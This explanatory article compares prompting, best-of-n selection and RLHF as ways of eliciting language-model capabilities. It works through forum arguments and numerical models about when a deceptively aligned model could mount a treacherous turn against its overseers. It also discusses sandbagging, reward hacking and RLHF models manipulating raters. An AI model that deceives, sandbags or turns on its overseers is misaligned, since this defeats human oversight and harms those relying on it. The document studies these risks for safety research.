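# Prompting, output selection and RLHF as ways of drawing out a language model's capabilities, and what each means for safety

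## Prompting, output selection and RLHF: how each works

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it is called a pretrained model, or base model. It will continue an essay, a forum thread or a half-finished program, but it has not been trained to be useful to the person who typed the opening words. Developers have three main ways of getting useful work out of it. They can choose its input carefully (prompting), draw many outputs and keep the best (selection), or change the model itself by training it to produce outputs that people rate highly, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

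Prompting, output selection and RLHF can all get more out of a model than it shows by default, but to different degrees, which may affect safety. In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested that RLHF is reasonably likely to be safer than prompting, because it draws out more of a model's capabilities and so lets a developer reach a given level of performance with a less capable model.

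### Abilities a model has but does not show

Training a model to predict text gives it, as a by-product, a good deal of knowledge and skill worth drawing out. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why with an arithmetic problem. If a training text contains "What is 347 × 28?" and then the start of a worked solution, a model needs some working version of long multiplication to predict the rest well. Similarly, predicting the moves in records of chess games requires knowing the rules of chess.

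But a model trained to predict text learns to produce the likely continuation, which may not be the best one. If people usually answer a question badly, a bad answer is the accurate prediction, even if the model could have produced a better one. A less clear-cut example comes from *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), in which code models produced the buggy version of a passage far more often than the corrected one, although their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall. Yet a measure based on the models' token probabilities (a token is a word or part of one) favoured the corrected version. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy from a model's internal activations what sort of outside help a user's request called for, but the same models did significantly worse when the researchers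 asked them to classify the requests in words. Neither result proves that the model could have done better if asked differently, and the classifier's own training may account for some of its accuracy, but both results are consistent with a model having more knowledge or ability than its answers show.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Telling a model to act as a professional French translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this definition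 leaves out abilities that a little further training would easily bring out, so a wider term is useful. A model's latent capability is the best performance it could give on a task if something made full use of the abilities it already has.

Elicitation is any procedure that gets a model to show more of its latent capability. The elicitation gap is the difference between that latent capability and what a given method obtains. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because nobody knows the model's full capability. Each success shows the least the model can do, and a better prompt may always get more out of it. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have sometimes drawn new capabilities out of models long after release.

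The evaluation organisation METR (2024) tested the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on moderately easy computer and question-answering tasks, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model succeeded on about 5% of them. A version that OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30% in the same simple set-up. Some of the difference is probably due to weak prompting, since METR had spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, and some may be due to abilities learned from the extra training.

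Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses "elicitation" more strictly, for a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might do once deployed. This requires more than a higher score, because the procedure must rule out every reason a model might underperform, including imitation of human limits, a trained aversion to harmful tasks, and sandbagging (performing below its ability on purpose, or because someone trained it to).

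### Prompting

A small task from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) can illustrate all three methods. The paper introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code. The task is to write a short Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers in even positions. Positions count from zero, so [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. Unit tests, small programs that run the function on known inputs, check whether it works. A single output from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passed with probability 0.17, so the model could write this function but failed in about five attempts out of six.

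A model's output probabilities depend on everything in its input, so changing the input makes a different continuation likely without changing the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model). The simplest change is to add an instruction, such as a programmer's note that positions count from zero. The programmer can also put worked examples before the task, such as three similar functions with correct solutions, to make a correct solution the likely continuation. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. A third option is to ask for a plan in words before any code. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but what it writes becomes part of its input, so writing out the steps gives it intermediate results to build on.

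*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested several prompts on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, without changing the model's weights. The model got 17.7% right when given only the question, and 33.8% when the prompt also included eight examples with answers but no reasoning. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no examples, raised accuracy to 78.7%, and eight examples that spelled out their reasoning raised it to 93.0%. OpenAI had already trained this model to follow instructions, so it wasn't a base model, but the same sentence also raised the accuracy of Google's pretrained PaLM from 25.5% to 66.1%. The sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

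People can search for a good prompt themselves or have a program do it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which two of its authors each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of GPT-3's input, and an automatic scorer picked the winner. In automatic prompt search, a program proposes many wordings, tries each on sample tasks and keeps whichever scores best. It can also replace the words with numerical vectors and adjust those directly (a "soft prompt"), which starts to resemble training.

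### Selection

In output selection, a developer runs the model n times on the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of each token, scores every output, and returns the one with the highest score. This changes neither the input nor the model's weights. The procedure is also called best-of-n sampling, reranking, filtering or rejection sampling.

If each attempt at the list function passes with probability 0.17, ten independent attempts include at least one working function about 84% of the time, and twenty-five attempts about 99%. A harder problem from the same set, undoing a simple scrambling of letters, had a pass probability of 0.005, so a hundred attempts would include a success only about 39% of the time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It describes what a perfect selector could achieve, and real selectors are usually imperfect.

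How much output selection helps depends on the scorer. Chen and colleagues tested two scorers on a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. With one output per problem, the model solved 37.7% of their test set. When they generated a hundred outputs per problem and chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, it solved 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to choose instead, it solved 77.5%. Most of the gain came from having a reliable check, but ordinary users rarely have a full set of tests.

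In a majority vote, the developer samples many chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, with no need for an outside check. In the comparison by Kojima and colleagues, voting raised PaLM's step-by-step score on MultiArith from 66.1% to 89.0%. Voting works when answers are easy to compare, as numbers are. Two correct functions can look different, so for the list task a developer would have to run all the candidates on the same inputs and group those whose results agree. Voting fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

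Essays and advice have neither a test suite nor a single right answer, so a developer can instead use a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict which output people would prefer. RLHF also depends on a reward model.

### RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues set out what became the standard method and used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This produced a sensible starting model, but demonstrations have limits. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

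So the contractors then ranked outputs. For each prompt they saw between four and nine responses and put them in order, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On these the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. The training assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

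Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. The data are noisy, as contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy.

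The next step is to update the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the model's weights to make responses that score better than expected more likely and those that score worse less likely, while limiting the size of each update. This process repeats over many thousands of prompts.

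The score includes a deduction for drifting from the starting model. If the updated model gives a response eight times the probability that the starting model gave it, the deduction is the natural logarithm of eight, about 2.1, times a constant set by the developer. The average of that logarithm over the updated model's own outputs is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It measures, in units called nats, how far the updated model's probability distribution has moved from the starting model's. Liu and colleagues explain that the deduction is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a model free to drift may find responses that exploit the reward model's flaws. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the update, because RLHF alone had made the model worse on certain public language tests.

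Contractors would rank several attempts at the list function. If they run the code, they will rank the working versions highest. If they only read it, they may rank a tidy, well-commented function that adds up the wrong numbers above an ugly one that works, and the reward model will learn the same preference. Developers hope that after the model has trained on many such tasks, a single attempt will pass far more often than 17% of the time.

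The tidy but wrong function is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper calls the score being optimised the proxy reward, and the score that stands for what people want the gold reward. Up to a point, raising the proxy reward also raises the gold reward. Past that point, the gold reward stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is overoptimisation. It can happen under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, since both optimise the same imperfect score.

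### Whose feedback?

In the narrow sense, "RLHF" means the procedure above, with a reward that comes from human judgements. Shlegeris used the term more broadly, for reinforcement learning on any overseer's evaluation of what a model does, whether the overseer is an unaided person, a person with AI assistance or something else.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judgement with an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. For the list function, the reward would be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, with no reward model or human rater involved. Much of the evidence since 2025 concerns this kind of training. It doesn't fit easily within even the broad sense of RLHF, because Shlegeris mentioned training on automated rewards, such as a curriculum of mathematics problems, as a separate and possibly worse plan. The weight update may be much the same,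 but the errors in the reward are different. A test suite can miss faults and will pass a program that merely recognises the test inputs (an instance of reward hacking), but it doesn't give higher scores for nice comments, as a rater might. A finding about one kind of reward therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other, and any claim about what "RL" does to a model needs to specify the kind of reward.

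### Costs, reversibility and combinations

| | Prompting | Selection | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input | Which output reaches the user | The weights |
| Paid once | The search for a prompt | The scorer, if it needs training | Human judgements, reward model, training run |
| Paid on every query | Longer input, plus any written reasoning | n outputs and their scoring | Roughly what the starting model cost, for outputs of similar length |
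| How to undo it | Remove the prompt | Stop selecting | Return to a saved copy of the old weights |

Which method takes the least compute depends on how often people will use the result. Generating a hundred samples for one hard problem takes much less compute than a training run, but doing so for each of a million queries may take more.

A developer who kept the old weights can easily undo a change by going back to them, but this doesn't affect copies that other people already have. Outsiders can also undo changes that the developer wanted to keep. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small amount of further training removed a model's safety training.

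In practice, developers combine these methods. Marks and colleagues describe how a prompt formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant turns a base model into a rudimentary assistant, and how developers then train the model's weights on dialogues in the same format. The most elaborate agent in METR's experiments ran on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already trained further. METR refined the agent's prompts and tools, had it generate eight possible actions at every step, and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among them. The success rate of such a system reflects all the methods together, so measuring one method's contribution requires changing it while holding the others fixed.

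## The argument that stronger elicitation is safer, and the case against it

In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) wrote that RLHF seemed no worse to him than prompting a model or filtering its outputs. He thought it was reasonably likely to be safer than prompting, because it probably draws out more of a model's capabilities, so a less capable model could do the same task. Many commenters on AI safety forums that year thought that RLHF, which trains a model on human approval, was more dangerous than either alternative.

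Shlegeris hedged nearly every step of his argument and gave no measurements. He wrote the post quickly and said he hadn't had time to justify all its claims. He also claimed a safety advantage for RLHF only over prompting. The same reasoning would favour RLHF over output selection if RLHF elicits more than selection, but he said only that RLHF seems no worse than selection.

A commenter called Dalcy objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, asking why a technique should be safer because it gets more out of a model. The usual answer is that a developer benefits only from the ability a method brings out, while the danger may depend on all the ability the model has. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers would reject, might behave well until it can succeed at acting against its overseers, and then turn on them. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. At that point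 the model might use abilities that no prompt or training run had brought out. If so, latent capability that the developer can't use adds risk without benefit, and a method that leaves less of it unused is safer.

### A numerical example

Another reader of the post illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a developer wants to demonstrate a model with a hacking ability of 70. One pretrained model shows 50 by default and has a latent maximum of 100. RLHF raises the ability it shows by 40%, to 70. Prompting raises it by only 20%, to 60, so a developer who relies on prompting needs a model that starts at 70 / 1.2, or about 58.3. If that model also shows half of its maximum by default, its latent maximum is about 116.7 rather than 100.

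RLHF draws out 70% of a model's latent capability and prompting 60%. To reach a target of 70, a developer therefore needs a model with a latent capability of 100 when using RLHF (70 / 0.7), or about 116.7 when using prompting (70 / 0.6).

The reader then supposed that a model with a maximum above 105 would be deceptive and capable of a treacherous turn. The RLHF model stays below that threshold, and the prompted model exceeds it. Both models would exceed a threshold of 90, and neither would exceed one of 130. So in this example the choice of method matters only when the threshold is between 100 and 116.7, although RLHF is never worse.

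The reader also wanted a lower maximum for two reasons that don't depend on a treacherous turn. Accidents would be less severe, and performance would have less room to jump suddenly when somebody finds a better way to use an existing model. For example, later applying RLHF to the larger model would raise its performance from 70 to 81.7 without any new pretraining.

The example assumes that a given method realises the same fraction of a model's ability at any size. If prompting works better on larger models, the prompted model wouldn't need to be as large as 116.7. It would take experiments, rather than this example, to show whether a smaller trained model can match a larger prompted one.

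### Two reconstructions of the argument

Two commenters wrote out the reasoning as explicit premises in the discussion under Shlegeris's post. The first, a researcher who posts as davidad, supposed that AI systems need some level of performance, P1, to help people end the "acute risk period", the time during which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He also supposed that a treacherous turn needs a higher level, P2, and that each method turns an unaligned model with performance P into an aligned one with performance λP, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1 and depends on the method. His last premise was that the best available P grows somewhat gradually over time.

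A developer then looks for a time when λP is at least P1 but P is still below P2. This is possible only if λ is greater than P1/P2. With the numbers above, P1 is 70 and P2 is 105, so λ must be more than about 0.67. RLHF has a λ of 0.7, which is high enough, but prompting's 0.6 is too low.

Gradual growth matters here because the usable range is narrow. With RLHF, the developer needs a model with P between 100 and 105. If one generation of models reaches 95 and the next reaches 120, no model falls in that range, and the higher λ does not help. Davidad considered the argument valid but was "pretty skeptical" of the premise that growth is gradual. He was equally skeptical of the premise that a treacherous turn needs the higher level of performance, and of giving each method a single factor λ.

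Rohin Shah replied that much weaker premises would be enough. He dropped the single scale of performance and the assumption about growth. His version gives a model two latent abilities, P_S for the useful task and P_T for carrying out a treacherous turn. Each method multiplies these by its own factors, λ_S and λ_T, so the model's actual abilities are λ_S × P_S and λ_T × P_T. The developer wants the useful ability to reach its target while the dangerous ability stays below the level at which a treacherous turn would succeed.

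Shah's lemma compares two methods, A and B, applied to the same model, whose latent abilities are uncertain. If A has the higher λ_S and the two have equal λ_T, then A is at least as likely as B to give the developer enough useful ability without too much dangerous ability. This is because, for any pair of latent abilities where B works, A gives at least as much useful ability and exactly as much dangerous ability, so A works too. The premises are that RLHF has a higher λ_S than prompting and the same λ_T. Shah based the equality on Shlegeris's judgement, which he shared, that RLHF seems no worse than the alternatives.

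Shah didn't think these premises were literally true. He called the idea of a level of performance at a task a reasonable simplification. He wrote that the other premises hold only in expectation, because nobody knows the factors exactly, and that the lemma is therefore no longer a theorem. A made-up case shows how it can fail. Suppose a model has latent ability 120 on both scales, the useful target is 70, and a treacherous turn succeeds at 80. Prompting has λ_S = 0.6 and λ_T = 0.65, so it realises 72 on the useful task and 78 on the dangerous one, which meets the target and keeps a treacherous turn from succeeding. RLHF has λ_S = 0.7, while its λ_T is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, which also averages 0.65. It realises 84 on the useful task, but its dangerous ability is either 60 or 96, so a treacherous turn would succeed half the time. Shah still regarded the argument as strong unless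 someone has a reason to disbelieve the conclusion.

His lemma also differs from what Shlegeris claimed. It compares two methods on one model, and when λ_T is equal, the dangerous ability is the same under both. RLHF's only advantage in the lemma is extra usefulness, which leads to extra safety only if the developer responds by choosing a smaller model.

### Whether RLHF brings out dangerous ability too

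The premise that λ_T is equal across methods is the weakest part of Shah's version. The two models from the earlier example show its effect. The developer uses RLHF on the first, which has a latent maximum of 100, and prompting on the second, which has a latent maximum of 116.7. Both deliver 70 on the useful task. The illustrative figures below assume that each model's latent ability at a treacherous turn equals its latent useful ability, and that a treacherous turn needs an ability of 80 to succeed.

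| λ_T for RLHF | λ_T for prompting | Dangerous ability, RLHF model | Dangerous ability, prompted model | Which reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 | 81.7 | Prompted only |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 70 | 70 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 70 | RLHF only |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 116.7 | Both |

If λ_T is 0.7 for both methods, Shlegeris's conclusion holds. If it is 0.9 for RLHF and 0.6 for prompting, the RLHF model is more dangerous, even though it is smaller. For a fixed useful target, a method's dangerous ability is proportional to λ_T / λ_S, so the method with the lower ratio is safer. In this example, RLHF's λ_S is about 17% higher than prompting's, so RLHF is safer only if its λ_T is less than about 17% higher.

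That happens in the row with 0.7 and 0.6, where each method brings out dangerous ability as well as it brings out useful ability, and the two models end up equally dangerous. So for RLHF to be safer, it has to improve elicitation of the abilities the developer wants more than elicitation of those a treacherous turn requires. Being stronger in general isn't enough. Planning and persuasion are useful for both purposes, so it is hard to assume equal λ_T.

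A good reply is that a treacherous model wouldn't depend on its developer's method. If it is already pursuing its own aims, it may use all its abilities, so λ_T would be close to 1 under any method. In this case, shown in the last row, the smaller model has less dangerous ability, as Shlegeris's argument requires, although both models are over the line at 80. But a pretrained model that only predicts text may have no aims of its own, so its λ_T could be low until some kind of training changes that.

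Both reconstructions also focus on whether a model could carry out a treacherous turn, and do little to address whether it would try. If moving to a smaller model halved the chance that an attempt would succeed, but RLHF tripled the chance of an attempt, the overall risk would rise by half. Shlegeris accepted a version of this worry, writing that training on evaluations selects for models that look aligned, so a failure would be hard to detect, but said he knew of no compelling alternative to training on a reward signal. Another commenter, JanB, pointed out that a model that behaves well until it can defect is a problem for any reinforcement learning that judges only outputs, which makes it a poor reason to single out RLHF. It could still be a reason to prefer prompting, which uses no reward.

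### Whether developers hold the target fixed

Shlegeris's claim applies only to a developer who needs "some particular level of performance" and can use better elicitation to reach it with a smaller model. But a developer could instead keep the larger model and get better performance from it. In the example, RLHF raises the 116.7 model's performance from 70 to 81.7 without changing its latent maximum. If the danger depends on that maximum, the improvement doesn't make the model safer.

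A small rise in the target can cancel the whole benefit. With the danger line at 105 and RLHF realising 70% of latent capability, the highest safe target is 73.5. So a developer who raises the target from 70 by more than 5% crosses the line, just like the developer who prompts.

Some developers have a reason to stop at a fixed level of capability. Davidad's version of the argument concerns a specific job, and a model that can do that job doesn't need to be any better. A company running a narrow service, such as sorting customer emails, may also prefer the smallest model that does the job well, because smaller models usually take less compute per query. A company competing to sell the most capable general assistant has much less reason to hold back, and it may have trained the largest model it could afford before choosing how to elicit the model's abilities.

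Two points in Shlegeris's post suggest that many developers won't keep to a fixed target, though neither contradicts his claim about a developer who does. He thought it quite plausible that work on RLHF, most obviously ChatGPT, had noticeably sped up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). He also expected that someone who wanted to build AGI as fast as possible, with no concern for alignment, would use RLHF.

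### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in January 2023. One objection he considered was that RLHF is less safe than conditioning a generative model or than imitation learning, which trains a model to copy human demonstrations. He thought this was probably false when comparing equally useful models, but he called the question complicated and said he was uncertain. He suspected that the differences were small and that finding them would take experiments.

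Christiano's claim is weaker than Shlegeris's. He denied that RLHF is less safe at a given level of usefulness, but did not claim that it is safer because the model can be smaller. Some of his other views imply that any such advantage would be modest. He thought that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes at the time, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. If RLHF realises 70% of a model's ability and the best alternative realises 68%, then reaching a performance of 70 requires a model with a latent maximum of 100 with RLHF and 102.9 with the alternative, only about 3% more.

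Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* gives a more recent reason to expect a small difference, at least for RLHF in the narrow sense. It lists preference tuning as one of three kinds of training after pretraining, and describes it as largely about style and subtle human preferences, with a smaller gain in capabilities. Shlegeris's premise uses "RLHF" in the broad sense, so it could still be right even if preference tuning adds little to what prompting draws out.

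Training might also add new ability, which Shah allowed for by letting his factors exceed 1. It would then be misleading to say that RLHF makes better use of a less capable model, because the trained model would be more capable than the original. Its new abilities might also be useful in a treacherous turn.

Christiano also argued that there is a reason to use RLHF even if it is no safer at a fixed level of usefulness. If researchers avoid it, he wrote, people will take longer to realise what AI systems can do, so progress will be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realise their mistake. AI safety researchers call this build-up of unused capability an overhang. In the example, the overhang is 46.7 points for the prompted model and 30 for the RLHF model. Christiano also expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems,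 so he put less value on time gained before then.

One critic replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought a similar product trained on good example dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both figures are personal guesses that neither side could check. But a method that is harmless at a fixed level of usefulness could still add to the danger by helping developers get to more capable models sooner.

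### The case for conditioning a predictor

The most developed case on the other side is *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which calls conditioning "the safest known way" to elicit human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities from large language models. The paper starts from the hypothesis that a pretrained model predicts the world. On this view, the model infers what sort of world would have produced the text so far, then predicts what text that world would produce next. A prompt is evidence about which world this is. To get research out of such a model, a developer could show it that a good researcher has begun a project and ask for what the researcher writes a year later. The model would have to predict the intervening work in order to predict the result.

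Hubinger and colleagues think this is safer mainly because of the kind of goal that training might produce. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and does well in training only because this helps it achieve that goal later. They assume that training tends to find simpler solutions, and ask how much each kind of model would have to store beyond a good understanding of the world. Satisfying human preferences is a complicated goal even for a model that understands the world well. A deceptive model could avoid storing it by having a simple goal of its own and working out what its trainers want to see whenever necessary. Predicting the next token is already a simple goal, so a deceptive model would save much less by not storing it.

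Deception might still make a predictor somewhat simpler, because a predictor also needs some notion of where its data come from and how that source extends to new situations, and a deceptive model could work this out as it goes along. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider deception less likely in predictors than in models trained for complicated goals, but they don't rule it out.

Hubinger and colleagues give other reasons why pretraining may be safer than reinforcement learning. Predicting text gives a model little incentive to learn about its own situation, such as the fact that it is in training, and it would need this knowledge to deceive its trainers. Predicting text also doesn't directly reward long-term planning. A good predictor will still have some machinery for such planning, because it has to predict people who plan. Hubinger and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning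 could lead the model to use this machinery for its own planning.

They describe two ways this might happen. In the first, a developer trains a predictor to be helpful, and it might begin by predicting a very helpful agent. Further training could then strip away everything except that agent's core process for choosing actions, because the rest no longer affects the reward. The second arises because a prompt supplies the description of what to predict in the input, whereas after RLHF the model has to store that description in its weights. A detailed description of a helpful agent might take more storage than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns a high reward, so training might favour a deceptive agent with the simple goal.

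If either account is correct, RLHF could raise both λ_T and the chance that the model attempts a treacherous turn at all. But Hubinger and colleagues don't conclude that RLHF always does this. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces a model that is still a predictor, with a particular condition built in. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and think a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model would make it more likely to hold. They count such fine-tuning as a form of conditioning, along with prompting. They care about whether the resulting model is still a predictor, so their disagreement with Shlegeris is narrower than a choice between prompting and training.

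### Costs of conditioning, and replies

Careful conditioning is also more restrictive than ordinary prompt engineering. A prompt that calls for excellent reasoning may lead the model to infer that an AI wrote the text, especially once AI systems reason better than people. The model would then predict what that AI would write, and the AI could be malign. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want prompts that make the model predict only humans. This limits the approach to what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Even below that limit, asking for more capability means conditioning on something less likely, which raises the chance that the model predicts a malign AI.

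These restrictions strengthen Shlegeris's argument in one respect. A careful developer who can use only some prompts will draw out less of the model's ability, and so will need an even larger model to reach a given target. Hubinger and colleagues could answer that a larger predictor isn't dangerous as long as it predicts the right things. But they also warn that other people may use the same model, or an equally powerful one, less carefully. Even someone on the team that built it might ask, out of curiosity, for a prediction about their own great-grandchildren and get a manipulative answer. Anyone else with access can still use the latent capability that a careful developer leaves untouched, so a smaller model would be safer in this respect even without any attempt at a treacherous turn.

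The answers are also hard to check. When a model predicts what imaginary researchers would have written, an overseer can't directly confirm that the prediction is wrong, because those researchers don't exist. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a deceptive model more freedom in what it says. But they put little trust in spot checks anyway, and would rather prevent deceptive models from arising than contain them.

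A commenter on Christiano's post made a closely related argument, suggesting that a pretrained model is safer because its outputs reflect the actual world, and that RLHF distorts this in ways nobody understands. Christiano replied that most of the differences the commenter had in mind already appear after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. He could not see what safety property a model would lose by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text. Some kinds of conditioning, such as asking a model which action would lead to a chosen consequence, seemed to him far less safe than predicting demonstrators. He accepted that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if this means manipulating them.

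He also pointed out that a developer who conditions a model to do something useful is steering it towards goal-directed behaviour too. Much human writing comes from people pursuing goals, and an effective prompt will often call up a capable character with goals of its own. Another commenter thought there was still a difference, because a predictor that merely describes a misaligned character isn't itself working against its user, whereas a fine-tuned model might be. That is an advantage only if the model can describe the character's plans without helping to carry them out, and the distinction weakens once a developer connects the model to tools and runs whatever commands the character writes.

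Shlegeris thought research on using generative models safely was unpromising. He said he hoped to explain why at some point, but gave no argument in the post. Much of the thread concerned a different objection, that training breaks the link between what people approve of and what is true, while filtering preserves it. Whether that is right is partly a mathematical question.

Hubinger and colleagues propose experiments that would bear on both sides of the dispute. One would test whether signs of goal-directed behaviour increase as a model receives more RLHF. Another would test whether, for anything an RLHF model can do, some prompt gets the pretrained model to do the same. If such a prompt always exists, prompting falls short only because people fail to find it, and a better search for prompts would reduce the difference in λ_S on which Shlegeris's claim depends.

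## What theory says: how selection and training change a model's outputs

Davidad objects that RLHF breaks the link between what people approve of and what is true, while filtering preserves it. This is a claim about probabilities. A language model gives every possible output some probability, and selection and training both shift probability towards outputs with high scores. For best-of-n sampling, the new probabilities follow exactly from the old ones. For RLHF, they depend on how the training goes, but a short derivation gives the ideal end point.

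### The ideal result of RLHF

RLHF with a KL penalty tries to maximise the average score minus a constant, β, times the KL divergence from the starting model. Write p₀(x) for the probability that the starting model gives to an output x, p(x) for the trained model's probability, and r(x) for the score. With natural logarithms throughout, the quantity to maximise is

J = Σ p(x) [r(x) − β log(p(x)/p₀(x))].

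If β is zero, the best choice of p puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so a model asked for a story would write the same story every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, because maximizing the average score alone doesn't reward variety.

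If β is above zero, define a new distribution

p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + β log Z, and substituting this into J gives

J = β log Z − β × KL(p from p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when p equals p\*. The ideal RLHF model is therefore the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

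For example, suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the new probabilities are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With β = 0.25, they are 0.004, 0.084 and 0.912. With β = 10, they hardly differ from the original ones.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and p\* as the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the score counts as evidence. On this view, RLHF is a form of variational inference, which adjusts a network's weights to bring its distribution as close as possible to the posterior. Filtering is another way to approximate a posterior. Discarding unacceptable outputs and drawing again produces samples from the starting distribution with the unacceptable part removed. The target and the method of reaching it are therefore separate choices,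 and either can cause problems.

The formula also shows that ideal RLHF can't create an output that the starting model would never produce, because zero times anything is zero. But this rules out very little. Lawrence Chan pointed out in the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post that a language model gives every token a probability above zero, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens or the computer rounds their probabilities down to zero. So even a weak model has a tiny chance of writing any given proof. In practice, whether RLHF can draw out the proof depends on how small that chance is and how hard it is to raise.

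### What best-of-n does to the probabilities

Best-of-n sampling multiplies an output's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the output's rank by score, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ranks are scaled so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The multiplier follows because the best of n samples ranks below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. With n = 16, an output at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

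The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that win. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so the number of samples needed rises exponentially with the drift.

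*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the drift. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples a developer draws, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which is a drift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting distribution. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. The formula is a good approximation when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, so that the same output rarely turns up twice. That is plausible for an essay but not for a question like "What is the capital of France?", one of the prompts tested in the paper. Because the true drift is never above the formula's value, earlier comparisons that relied on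 the formula understated how much best-of-n gains for a given drift.

Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a variant that keeps drawing until an output passes a fixed score. If a fraction w of outputs pass, the variant takes 1/w draws on average, moves the distribution by log(1/w) nats, and produces an output that beats a fresh sample with probability 1 − w/2. To beat a fresh sample 90% of the time, a developer can accept only the top fifth of outputs, which takes five draws on average and moves the distribution by 1.61 nats. Best-of-n needs nine draws but moves the distribution by only 1.31 nats. When the score is an output's rank, the ideal RLHF distribution reaches the same 90% at about 1.30 nats. So when the number of possible outputs is very large, best-of-n gives almost the largest possible improvement per nat, and Beirami and colleagues find the same in their numerical examples.

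### How far selection can go

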